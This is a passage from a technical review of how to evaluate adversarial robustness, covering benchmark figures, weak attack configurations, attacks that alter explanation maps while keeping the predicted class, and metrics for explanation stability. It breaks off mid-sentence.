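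RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its leaderboard. As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 94.78% and 0.0% for a network with ordinary training. The 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues, trained on attacked images, is still listed at 44.04% robust accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher robust accuracy than the top entry, 74.97%, for a model called ViT-L/2. The table compares its results with the leaderboard averages that Bunzel calculated.

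| Benchmark | Models on leaderboard | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of ViT-L/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | – |

AutoAttack can also be too weak. RobustBench welcomes adaptive attacks, which testers design for a particular defence, and lists the lowest known accuracy for each model next to the AutoAttack figure. The two figures are the same or nearly the same for most entries. One model's accuracy, however, fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when testers replaced the gradient of one component with an approximation. Bunzel names this model as the most robust on CIFAR-10 based on the 75.28% figure, but at 73.10% it ranks below the top entry, which has 73.71%. Another model fell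 from 71.28% to 64.20% under perturbations computed on the model it was built from. A third fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, mainly under 30 restarts of Square Attack.

For one small network, the leaderboard also gives a lower limit on accuracy. A mathematical proof guarantees that the network classifies at least 32.24% of the test images correctly under any perturbation within the budget, and AutoAttack measured 32.64%. The true figure must lie between the two, so AutoAttack overestimated accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Few models have a proof this tight, and for the rest a tester has to judge the attack by how it behaves.

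### Ten steps that did less than one

A pair of studies from 2026 shows how easily an attack can fall short. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), Rajhans and Khawarey attacked small neural networks that detect phishing pages and malicious network traffic. They summarised each curve of accuracy against budget with a Robustness Index:

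RI = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε

Here Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack at budget ε. The index is the average accuracy over the range of budgets, computed as the area under the accuracy curve divided by the width of that range. For example, if accuracy fell in a straight line from 0.91 to 0.30, the index would be 0.605.

The phishing classifier had a clean accuracy of about 0.91. At the largest budget, 0.3 standard deviations per feature, its accuracy was 0.30 under FGSM but 0.72 under PGD. The corresponding indices were 0.62 and 0.76. PGD should be the stronger attack, because it can reach every perturbation that FGSM can and is designed to improve on it. The researchers attributed the reversal to how projection interacts with standardised features, and said that iterative attacks do not always beat single-step ones on tabular data.

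There is a simpler explanation. Their PGD took 10 steps of 0.01, so starting from the original input it could move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget. FGSM moved every feature by the full 0.30. (A random start could have taken PGD further, but they describe none.)

If this is right, the accuracy under PGD should fall until ε reaches 0.10 and then stay level, because the search can't use the rest of the budget. The reported index of 0.76 fits that pattern well. A linear fall from 0.91 to 0.72 over the first third of the range, followed by a plateau, would give 0.75, while a linear fall over the whole range would give 0.815.

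Reviewers asked about the anomaly, and Rajhans and Khawarey tested five step sizes in their follow-up study, always with 10 steps. These are the results for the network traffic data:

| Attack | Step size | Furthest a feature can move at ε = 0.30 | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
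| PGD | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |
| FGSM | – | 0.30 | 0.713 |

PGD is weaker than FGSM at every step size too small to use the full perturbation budget, and stronger at the two step sizes that are large enough. Doubling a step size that is already large enough makes almost no difference to the attack's strength.

The experiment settles the matter, but Rajhans and Khawarey's explanation of it is mistaken. They write that at a small budget such as 0.033, the ten steps add up to more than ε and the repeated clipping stops PGD from reaching the limit, while at a budget of 0.30, 10 × 0.01 = ε, so PGD recovers its full strength. But 10 × 0.01 is 0.10, and clipping a feature that has overshot the limit leaves it exactly on the limit, where FGSM would put it. PGD could therefore reach the limit at small budgets but not at large ones, the opposite of what they describe. This is supported by their first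 study, where the gap between the two attacks averaged 0.14 over all budgets but was 0.42 at the largest.

The mistake also affects their advice. They call the problem specific to standardised tabular data, but the arithmetic is the same for any type of data. Ten steps of 0.2/255 on an image would use only a quarter of an 8/255 budget. They also recommend a step size of ε divided by the number of steps. That is much better than a fixed 0.01, but a feature then reaches the limit only if all ten steps go the same way.

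The phishing classifier's robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 is at most 0.30, because FGSM reduced its accuracy to that level with perturbations within the budget. A tester who ran only PGD would have reported 0.72.

### A gradient estimate on a flat surface

An attack also failed, more subtly, in the follow-up study. Rajhans and Khawarey attacked XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. On the phishing data, its clean accuracy was 0.981. Its Robustness Index was 0.980 under ZOO, which would make it almost invulnerable, but only 0.362 under Square Attack.

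ZOO failed because the output of a decision tree is flat almost everywhere. A tree compares features with thresholds and gives the same output for all inputs that fall on the same side of each threshold. Suppose a tree outputs +1 when a feature is above 0.40 and −1 when it is below, and the feature is at 0.55. ZOO moves the feature by, say, 0.001, the output stays the same, and ZOO estimates a slope of zero. Yet lowering the feature by 0.16, well within a budget of 0.30, flips the output. With nearly all the slopes at zero, ZOO cannot determine which way to move the features, and its perturbation is little better than random noise. Square Attack makes larger changes and checks whether the loss went up, so it can cross the thresholds.

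A lack of evaluations does not explain ZOO's failure, since it had 980 per input at each budget and Square Attack had 150. Giving ZOO up to ten times as many steps did not change the XGBoost index on the phishing data. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that the failure is intrinsic to the flat surface. That goes slightly too far, because they varied the number of probes and steps but not the probe length, h. A longer probe would cross more thresholds and might give ZOO usable gradient estimates.

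Probe length may also explain why ZOO did somewhat better against a random forest, another method built from trees, with an index of 0.915. The researchers credit the forest's smoother boundaries. A forest's output is also flat between thresholds, but it has many more of them. Each tree in their forest could be up to 12 questions deep and contain up to 4,095 questions, compared with up to 63 for an XGBoost tree with a depth of 6. A short probe is therefore more likely to cross a threshold in the forest.

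The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost was consistent across datasets, averaging between 0.53 and 0.58 on each of the four over five repetitions. ZOO's perturbations did shift the model's SHAP explanations, which the study scores with a separate Explainability Stability Index.

Square Attack was the strongest of the three attacks on both kinds of tree model, but the order of the other two varied. Against the random forest on phishing data, HopSkipJump gave an index of 0.805, lower than ZOO's. On network traffic it gave 0.844, higher than ZOO's 0.806, while Square Attack reduced the same forest's index to 0.184. HopSkipJump had only 120 test inputs and a small number of evaluations, so its figures reflect those settings more than the method. A tester who had picked either of the weaker attacks would still have missed most of the failures.

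### Signs that an attack is too weak

Carlini and colleagues' two warning signs, accuracy that rises with the budget and accuracy above chance at a budget large enough to turn any image grey, apply to every attack. Several others are cheap to check:

- **An undefended network survives.** At the usual benchmark budgets, an image classifier with ordinary training should drop to roughly zero. If it doesn't, the attack code probably has a fault, such as a budget on the wrong scale.
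- **The perturbations stop short of the limit.** The tester can multiply the number of steps by the step size, and can also record the size of the final perturbations. If hardly any feature reaches ε and the classifier is still right, the search probably had too little reach.
- **PGD does worse than FGSM or random noise.** Any input that a simpler attack defeats within the same budget is one that PGD should have defeated too.
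- **More effort still helps.** If the loss is still rising at the last step, or accuracy keeps falling with extra steps or restarts, the search stopped too soon.
- **The gradient is exactly zero for many inputs.** The model may be flat, like a decision tree, or so confident that the loss has rounded to zero. A loss based on score differences fixes the second problem but not the first.
- **An attack without gradients wins.** If Square Attack, or a perturbation copied from another model, succeeds where PGD fails, the gradients are misleading. Researchers call this gradient masking. An automated check in *Auto-ART* (2026) caught 11 of 12 known cases, so a clean result from such a check is reassuring but doesn't replace running the second attack.

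## Attacking the explanation while the prediction stays the same

An explanation attack can reuse most of projected gradient descent. The tester replaces the classification loss with a measure of how much the explanation map has changed, then takes small steps that increase that measure. This is harder than attacking the prediction because the perturbed input has to keep its class and because many explanation maps are themselves gradients. For these maps, the search needs the gradient of a gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in the most common kind of network.

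### Three ways to move a map

Ghorbani and colleagues searched within an ℓ∞ budget for the perturbation that moves the map furthest without changing the class. For the input gradient, their map I(x) gives pixel j the score

I(x)_j = |∂S_c/∂x_j| / Σ_i |∂S_c/∂x_i|

where c is the predicted class. Dividing by the sum makes the importance scores add up to 1. Without this step, an attack could appear to succeed by doubling every score, which leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged.

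A natural way to measure the movement is to count the pixels that drop out of the top k, but this number changes in jumps, so it gives the search no slope to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore used three smoother objectives:

- **Top-k attack:** lower the total score of the k pixels that ranked highest in the original map.
- **Mass-centre attack:** move the map's centre of mass, the average pixel position weighted by importance, as far as possible from where it was.
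- **Targeted attack:** raise the total score of a region that the attacker has chosen.

Suppose four pixels in a row have scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and a perturbation changes these to 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The total score of the original top two pixels falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the centre of mass moves from position 1.8 to 3.2, and the score of the fourth pixel rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Here one perturbation does well on all three objectives, but on a real image the best perturbation can differ between objectives.

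The search itself is short:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen objective with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a step α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip the result so that no pixel is more than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for P steps, keeping every image along the way.
6. Discard the images whose predicted class has changed, and return the one with the largest value of the objective.

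When the mass-centre attack starts at the original image, the centre hasn't moved yet, so the distance is zero and has no useful gradient. If the software computes both centres with the same network, the search may never leave that image. A random start, as in PGD, avoids this.

### Results on 512 images

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 correctly classified ImageNet images on SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. They tested the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. Each attack took 300 steps of 0.5 on the 0–255 scale. Those steps could change a pixel by up to 150 in total, about 19 times a perturbation limit of 8, so the attacks had enough steps to reach that limit.

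When random noise shifted every pixel up or down by 8, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels from an image this size would share about 2%. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced the overlap much further. The noise disturbed only local patches and left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact, whereas the mass-centre attack moved the highlighted area to another part of the image.

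The top-k and mass-centre attacks scored about the same on overlap and rank correlation, but the mass-centre attack changed the maps more visibly. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack. Maps were harder to disturb for CIFAR-10 images than for ImageNet images, which have far more pixels.

There are no averages for the targeted attack, because each image needs its own target region. In one example, the network correctly recognised a trailer truck, and a perturbation with a budget of 8 moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above it.

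The researchers also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training images that affected it most. They used a classifier that distinguishes roses from sunflowers and took a single gradient-sign step with a budget of 8. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

### Copying a map from another image

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set themselves a harder goal, which was to make the map match a complete picture of the attacker's choice. They minimised

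L(δ) = ‖I(x + δ) − T‖² + γ ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖²

where T is the target map, p is the network's output for all classes, and γ sets how much weight the output gets. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second discourages any change in the output. In one example, a picture of a dog receives the explanation map of a cat. In another, the map spells out the words "this explanation was manipulated".

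The experiments covered six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, with 100 random ImageNet images for each method and 500 to 1,500 steps per image. The resulting explanation maps closely resembled their targets, and every image kept its predicted class. The change in the vector of class probabilities had a median length of about 0.001. Results were similar on three other networks.

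Nothing in the loss limits the size of the perturbation. The perturbations stayed small in practice, and the researchers checked afterwards that the original and altered images were alike. To use this attack in a test with a fixed perturbation budget, a tester has to add the clipping step from Ghorbani and colleagues' algorithm.

Targeted attacks are good evidence that someone could deliberately deceive a user. They are less suitable for measuring stability, because an attack that fails to produce the cat's map may still move the dog's map a long way in another direction.

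### The zero-gradient problem and the softplus substitute

Most image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. A network built from ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear, so its input-gradient map is constant within each piece and jumps when the input crosses into the next.

A search that relies on slopes fails here because the explanation map is flat. The map's derivative is zero, so the sign of the derivative is also zero, and step 3 of the algorithm leaves the image unchanged. The tester would then record perfect stability. ZOO failed on decision trees for the same reason, except that the prediction was flat rather than the explanation.

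Both groups solved the problem by running the search on a smooth copy of the network, in which softplus replaces each ReLU:

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

The larger β is, the closer the copy is to the original. However, a closer copy also gives the search less to follow. At z = 0.1, where ReLU outputs 0.1 and has a slope of 1, the figures are:

| β | Output | Slope | Rate at which the slope changes |
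|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.73 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.99995 | 0.005 |

The attack depends on the values in the last column, which are zero for ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues raised β from 10 to 100 during the search, so that it began with useful slopes and ended close to the real network. This helped slightly but wasn't essential. For DenseNet-121, they had to raise β from 30 to 300 instead, because at lower values the copy's explanation maps did not resemble the original's.

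After the search, the tester has to run the perturbed image through the original ReLU network and record the class and map it produces. A perturbation that works only on the copy is not evidence about the classifier under test. Both groups ran this check and found that their perturbations worked on the original networks.

The problem is less severe for some other explanation methods. Integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the distance from the baseline, which changes smoothly with the input, so part of the slope remains. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes importance scores back through the network layer by layer. Its rules do not explicitly use the second derivative, and raising β gradually gave no speed-up for LRP.

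### Keeping the class fixed

Ghorbani and colleagues' algorithm checks the class only at the end, when it discards images whose class has changed. Dombrowski and colleagues instead penalise changes in the output throughout the search. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, built the condition that the class stays the same into a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of perturbed images and repeatedly combines and mutates the best ones. An image's fitness is the distance its map has moved, made negative if its class has changed, so any image that keeps its class ranks above every image that doesn't.

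If a test checks only that the predicted class stays the same, an attack can pass even if it lowers the classifier's confidence. With 1,000 classes, for example, confidence could fall from 95% to 40% without changing the predicted class. Ghorbani and colleagues found no significant change in confidence, so their attacks did not depend on lowering it, but another attack might.

A penalty on output changes keeps the confidence nearly constant but doesn't guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. If two classes have probabilities of 0.5004 and 0.4996, an output change of about 0.001 can swap them. A penalty can also make explanations look more stable than they are, because it steers the search away from perturbations that would change the map greatly but cause only a harmless shift in confidence.

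The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies to probabilities or raw scores. Raw scores of 10 and 0 give the leading class a probability above 99.99%, and so do scores of 20 and 0. A penalty on probabilities is therefore nearly the same in both cases, although most explanation methods work on the raw scores. In their tests on other networks, Dombrowski and colleagues kept the raw scores roughly constant, which is stricter.

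When testing explanation stability, it is enough to check that the predicted class stays the same, provided the tester also reports how much the confidence changed. Readers can then tell whether the explanation changed while confidence held steady or only as confidence fell.

### Attacks without access to the network

These gradient attacks need the network's internals. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) showed that an attacker who sees only the outputs and the explanation maps can also make an image's explanation resemble a target map. The method, AttaXAI, adds random noise to the image many times, records the loss for each noisy version, and combines the results to estimate which direction lowers the loss. It uses the same loss as Dombrowski and colleagues, but needs no softplus copy of the network because it never differentiates the network.

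AttaXAI used up to 50,000 queries per image, though many runs stopped improving at about 25,000. The predicted class never changed, but the attack also doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, which kept growing. On VGG-16 with ImageNet images, the distance to the target map fell by about a third between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, while the difference from the original image more than tripled. Some of the benefit of extra queries therefore came from larger perturbations.

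Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, reduced the attack to a single step. If the classifier thinks an image is a dog, and its second choice is a cat, the attacker does the following:

1. Find the image that the classifier most confidently calls a cat.
2. Ask for its explanation map and select the share k of features with the highest positive scores.
3. At those positions only, mix a fraction α of the cat image into the dog image.

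The new value at each selected position is (1 − α) times the dog's value plus α times the cat's. Pesce and colleagues judged visibility by structural similarity instead of a norm, but the formula implies an ℓ∞ limit of α times the brightness range. Setting α = 0.03 keeps every change below 8/255, while α = 0.15 allows changes of up to 38/255.

They compared the attack with Gaussian noise on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B16. The table gives some of their results for DeepLIFT SHAP, an explanation method that averages DeepLIFT over several reference inputs. The change in the map is the sum of the absolute differences divided by the sum of the original scores, so it can exceed 100%. Confidence changes are in percentage points.

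| Network | α | Share of features | Map change: attack | Map change: noise | Confidence change: attack | Confidence change: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 1.06 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.15 | 80% | 110.6% | 96.4% | 16.76 | 6.92 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.03 | 1% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.03 | 10% | 71.9% | 31.5% | 1.08 | 0.18 |
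| ViT-B16 | 0.15 | 80% | 188.8% | 122.0% | 12.97 | 2.74 |

On the transformer, the attack is clearly better than noise. On ResNet-18, it is only a little better, and when it changes 1% or 5% of the features, it does worse than noise at every α tested. Pesce and colleagues nevertheless write that their method "significantly outperforms the baseline". For ResNet-18 with this explanation method, most of the change in the explanation looks like ordinary sensitivity to noise.

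The procedure also does not check whether the predicted class stays the same, and it mixes in features of the class most likely to replace the original one. At weak settings the confidence hardly changes, so few images can have switched class. When the confidence changes by 16.76 points on average, some images may well have switched, and a stability test would have to exclude them.

### Explanations of vision-language models

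CLIP, a model that links images with text, can classify an image by turning it and a caption for each class into vectors, then picking the class whose caption is most similar to the image. It also produces a vector for each patch of the image, and one kind of explanation map shows how similar each patch is to a given caption.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked these maps with X-Shift. One part of its loss makes selected patches more similar to a text the attacker chooses, such as "ground", and the remaining patches less similar. Another part preserves the predicted class, and two more make the new map sharper. They call the attack "grey-box", but it uses the model's gradients, so someone who sees only the outputs could not run it.

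They measured overlap as the number of patches in the top set both before and after the attack, divided by the number in the top set at either time. It averaged 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, depending on the version of CLIP. On two sets of captioned photographs, it averaged 0.56 to 0.61 (MS-COCO) and 0.73 to 0.87 (Flickr30k). An overlap of 0.45 means that 62% of the top patches stayed in the top set, and 0.87 means that 93% did. The attack therefore changed the ImageNet maps substantially but left some of the Flickr30k maps almost unchanged.

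Under X-Shift, no probability changed by more than 0.004 on average, but this doesn't show that the predicted classes stayed the same. When Babadi and Karimipour ran FGSM and PGD on two example images, some of those attacks changed the class while shifting the probabilities by as little as 0.0014. They report the class under X-Shift directly only for these two images, and it stayed the same in both.

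In those examples, X-Shift had a budget of 4/255 and reduced the overlap to 0.23 and 0.50. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 128/255, enough to turn any image almost uniformly grey. They changed the maps more, reducing the overlap to between 0.06 and 0.38, but they also changed the class every time. The comparison shows that attacking the prediction is a poor way to get a misleading map with the right class, but not how the methods compare at equal budgets.

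Babadi and Karimipour also removed parts of the loss to show that each was necessary, but the text contradicts the table. According to the text, the version with only the explanation term produces the strongest shift, yet in the table that version has the highest overlap, 0.82, and the version with no explanation term has the lowest, 0.72. Swapping the two rows would resolve most of the contradictions but not all, so the experiment can't show which terms matter.

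### Telling a stable explanation from a failed attack

If the map hardly changes, either the explanation is stable or the search was too weak. The random-noise baseline helps show which, but it can't replace the attack. Huang and colleagues gave their genetic algorithm and random sampling 500,000 samples each and compared the largest map change that each found. The average change, in mean squared error, was 42.4 for the genetic algorithm and 0.59 for random sampling on CIFAR-10, and 3.2 and 0.013 on CelebA, a set of face photographs. Random sampling alone would have underestimated the change in the CelebA maps by a factor of about 250.

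Several checks for prediction attacks also apply to explanation attacks. According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), multi-step attacks should outperform single-step ones, and attacks that use gradients should outperform those that don't. If AttaXAI or a genetic algorithm changes the explanation map more than the gradient attack does within the same perturbation budget, the gradients are probably misleading. The tester should then check that the softplus copy gives roughly the same maps as the original network, and that the perturbation isn't zero.

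Requiring the class to stay the same can also hide a failed attack. Suppose 290 of 300 steps produce images with a different class. The algorithm then picks from the remaining ten, which may be the earliest and least perturbed. The map looks stable only because the search kept crossing the class boundary. Counting the discarded images reveals this problem, and adding a penalty on the output can keep the search within the original class.

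An attack can also be checked by giving it a very large budget. If every pixel can take any value, the attacker can replace the image with a different one of the same class, so the attack should change the map at least as much as the maps of two such images differ. An attack that changes it much less is not working. If the maps of different images are already nearly identical, the explanation method may be stable only because its output depends little on the input.

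Perturbations made for another explanation method or another network are also worth trying. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and Mardziel, 2020) found that how well attacks transfer between explanation methods is related to the smoothness of the model's decision surface. Transfer between networks can depend on the direction. X-Shift perturbations made on CLIP ViT-B/32 gave an overlap of 0.63 on the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, but those made on ViT-L/14 gave 0.86 on ViT-B/32. A successful transfer proves that the explanation map can change, but a failure proves very little.

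All these checks can expose a weak attack, but none can prove that an explanation is stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide a limited proof. They add random noise to an image 100 times, compute a map each time, and record whether each pixel is among the top K% of scores. If a statistical test shows that a pixel falls on the same side of that line with a probability above 75%, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

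R = σ Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

can move it to the other side in the smoothed map. Here σ is the size of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

When the researchers computed maps at the level of individual pixels, the share of certified pixels differed greatly between methods. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, had the largest share, followed by LRP. The input gradient, integrated gradients and two related methods had almost no certified pixels. At the network's last layer, the gradient maps on ResNet-18 were among the most stable, but they showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image and were no better than chance at locating the right object.

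The guarantee covers only very small perturbations. On a 0–1 scale, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.10, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness step. The budget of 8/255 that Ghorbani and colleagues used allows perturbations about 120 times as long. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed map, so the ordinary map of the same image may still be easy to manipulate. The method certifies a pixel only if the noisy maps agree often enough, so a pixel without a certificate may still be stable.

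## Measuring how far an explanation has moved

Whether an explanation looks stable depends partly on how the tester measures the change. Suppose a classifier has five features, and a perturbation changes their importance scores from a to b:

a = (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04)

b = (0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.06, 0.04)

The first and third features have traded places. An analyst who reads the top three features as an unordered list sees no difference, but an analyst who investigates only the top feature now investigates a different one.

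### Comparing two maps

**Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-scoring features that stay in the top k. In the example it is 1.0 for k = 3, 0.5 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 1. Babadi and Karimipour instead divided the number of shared features by the number that appear in at least one of the two top sets, which gives 0.33 for k = 2.

**Spearman's rank correlation** compares the whole ranking. If d_i is the change in feature i's rank, and no scores are tied,

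ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

The ranks go from (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) to (3, 2, 1, 4, 5), so Σ d_i² = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Kendall's rank correlation counts pairs of features instead. Seven of the ten keep their order and three reverse, which gives (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. However, *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses the same name for the share of pairs that keep their order, here 0.7, so readers need to check which version a paper reports.

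**Cosine similarity** compares the directions of the two maps:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖₂ ‖b‖₂) = 0.2552 / 0.2952 = 0.86

**ℓ2 distance** is √(Σ(a_i − b_i)²), here √0.08 or 0.28. Unlike the other measures, it is larger when the maps are less alike.

**Structural similarity (SSIM)** is for images. It compares the averages μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab of the two maps within small windows, then averages over the windows:

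SSIM = (2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂))

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Treating the five scores as one window and ignoring the constants gives 0.58.

Rank correlation can be misleading on images because it gives pixels that nobody looks at the same weight as the most important ones. A 224 × 224 map has 50,176 pixels. Reversing the order of the top 1,000 would lower Spearman's correlation by only about 0.00002, while shuffling the bottom half at random would lower it by about 0.125. Top-k overlap has the opposite weakness because it ignores everything below the cut-off. It also penalizes a move of one pixel as much as a move across the image.

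Chen, Guo and colleagues argue in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* that ℓp distances between maps diverge from human perception, and they measure the stability of the top k features instead. For images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the shift in the map's centre of mass matched the visible change better than top-1,000 overlap or rank correlation did. If the five features above lie in a row, the centre of mass moves from position 2.04 to 2.44.

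The best measure depends on how people use the map. Top-3 overlap suits an analyst who checks three features per alert, while a doctor choosing where to take a biopsy needs to know how far the highlighted area moves. The tester should choose the measure, and k, before seeing the results, because with the scores above a tester could easily pick whichever k makes the explanation look stable.

### Normalisation, sign and resolution

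The table shows how the measures respond to four changes to the same map a.

| Change | Top-1 overlap | Top-3 overlap | Spearman | Cosine | ℓ2 distance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third scores swap | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Same swap, with each feature split into four equal pixels | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Every score doubles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
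| First score goes from 0.40 to −0.40 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.80 | −0.13 |

Doubling every score produces a larger ℓ2 distance than the swap does. Dividing each map by its sum, as Ghorbani and colleagues do, removes this effect of scale, as does scaling each map to unit norm, as in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022). If that norm is ℓ2, the squared distance between two maps equals 2(1 − cosine similarity), so there is no need to report both distance and cosine similarity. But if every score falls by 99%, the normalised map stays the same even though the classifier has almost stopped responding to its input.

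SSIM can be close to 1 for almost any two maps that are each scaled to sum to 1. On a 224 × 224 map scaled this way, the average pixel value is about 0.00002. Software that assumes a 0–1 brightness scale commonly sets SSIM's constants c₁ and c₂ to 0.0001 and 0.0009, which are much larger than the other terms in the formula. The tester should rescale the maps first or set the constants to suit them.

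In the last row of the table, a feature that counted in favour of the predicted class now counts against it. If the tester takes absolute values first, that change disappears and every measure shows a perfect match. Taking absolute values also raises the cosine similarity between unrelated maps. For two maps of independent, normally distributed scores, it rises from near 0 to about 0.64. A cosine of 0.86 between absolute maps is therefore weaker evidence of stability than the same value between signed maps.

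Splitting each feature into four pixels leaves the explanation the same but halves the ℓ2 distance and reduces the top-3 overlap from 1 to 0. The tester should therefore set k as a share of the pixels. Wang and colleagues prefer cosine distance for comparisons across datasets because its range doesn't depend on the number of input features. Grad-CAM stretches a 14 × 14 grid over the image, so the top 1,000 pixels of a 224 × 224 map cover only about four of the original cells, and the overlap is much less precise than the pixel count suggests.

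### Which class to explain

A map can explain the originally predicted class or whichever class the classifier now predicts. These are the same in an explanation attack that keeps the label fixed, but many studies compute maps for perturbations from a prediction attack, where the predicted class can change. In a two-class model with a single score, evidence for one class is evidence against the other, so a signed map changes sign when the software switches to explaining the new class. This switch alone changes a cosine of 0.9 to −0.9.

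When a perturbation changes an input's label, explaining the original class before and after the perturbation still shows which evidence for that class weakened, but those results belong in a separate column from the stability scores. The tester should also state how many inputs changed label and how many kept it, because at larger perturbation sizes the inputs that keep their label tend to be the easy ones.

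### Separating the attack from ordinary noise

LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad all use random samples, so running one of them twice on the same input can give two different maps. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that LIME's map often changes when only the random seed changes. SmoothGrad's map also depends on how many noisy copies it averages. In an example they chose as an extreme case, using one network and one ImageNet picture, the map made from 50 copies had an average SSIM of only 0.36 with maps made from 100 to 800 copies.

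Some authors use "stability" to mean this repeatability. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) defines it as the average similarity across repeated runs of one explainer, without perturbing the input. A deterministic explainer would get a perfect score under that definition but could still be easy to attack.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, worked out how far down a ranking the order is reliable. They ran each explainer 50 times on the same record and estimated the distribution of every feature's score. The distance between two distributions is

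d = 1 − (area under the lower of the two curves) / (area under the higher)

which is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. An explanation is "k-stable" if k is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least some chosen distance apart.

Suppose each score in a varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. The distance is 0.99 between the features scoring 0.40 and 0.30, but only 0.55 between those scoring 0.06 and 0.04. If the last two features swap after a perturbation, the explainer's own randomness could easily be the cause. With a threshold of 0.9, the explanation is 4-stable, which slightly overstates its stability because the fourth and fifth features could swap on the next run.

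Conti and colleagues compared explainers on 50 records from each of four datasets. For a random forest, SHAP's reliable ranking was at least as long as LIME's on 74% to 100% of the records, depending on the dataset. They also tested DiCE, which explains a prediction by finding changed inputs that would get a different prediction. Its scores would have been hard to interpret without a control that assigns importance at random, which did at least as well as DiCE on 34% to 96% of the records.

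A test under attack needs similar reference points. For each explainer, the tester should report the similarity between:

- two runs on the unperturbed input, with different seeds
- the original map and the map after random noise of ±ε
- the original map and the map after the attack, at the same ε
- the maps of unrelated inputs, as a measure of chance agreement

Suppose the top-10 overlap is 0.95 between two runs, 0.60 under noise and 0.55 under attack. The explanation is unstable, but the attack changes it only slightly more than noise does. If the overlaps are instead 0.95, 0.93 and 0.55, the explanation is stable under ordinary noise but has a weakness that only a search reveals. It is also unfair to compare an attack that keeps the worst of 300 maps with a single noisy image, so the tester should report the worst of 300 noisy images as well as the average.

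### Dividing the change by something

Several measures divide the change in the map by the size of whatever caused it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, estimated a local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the map changes near x:

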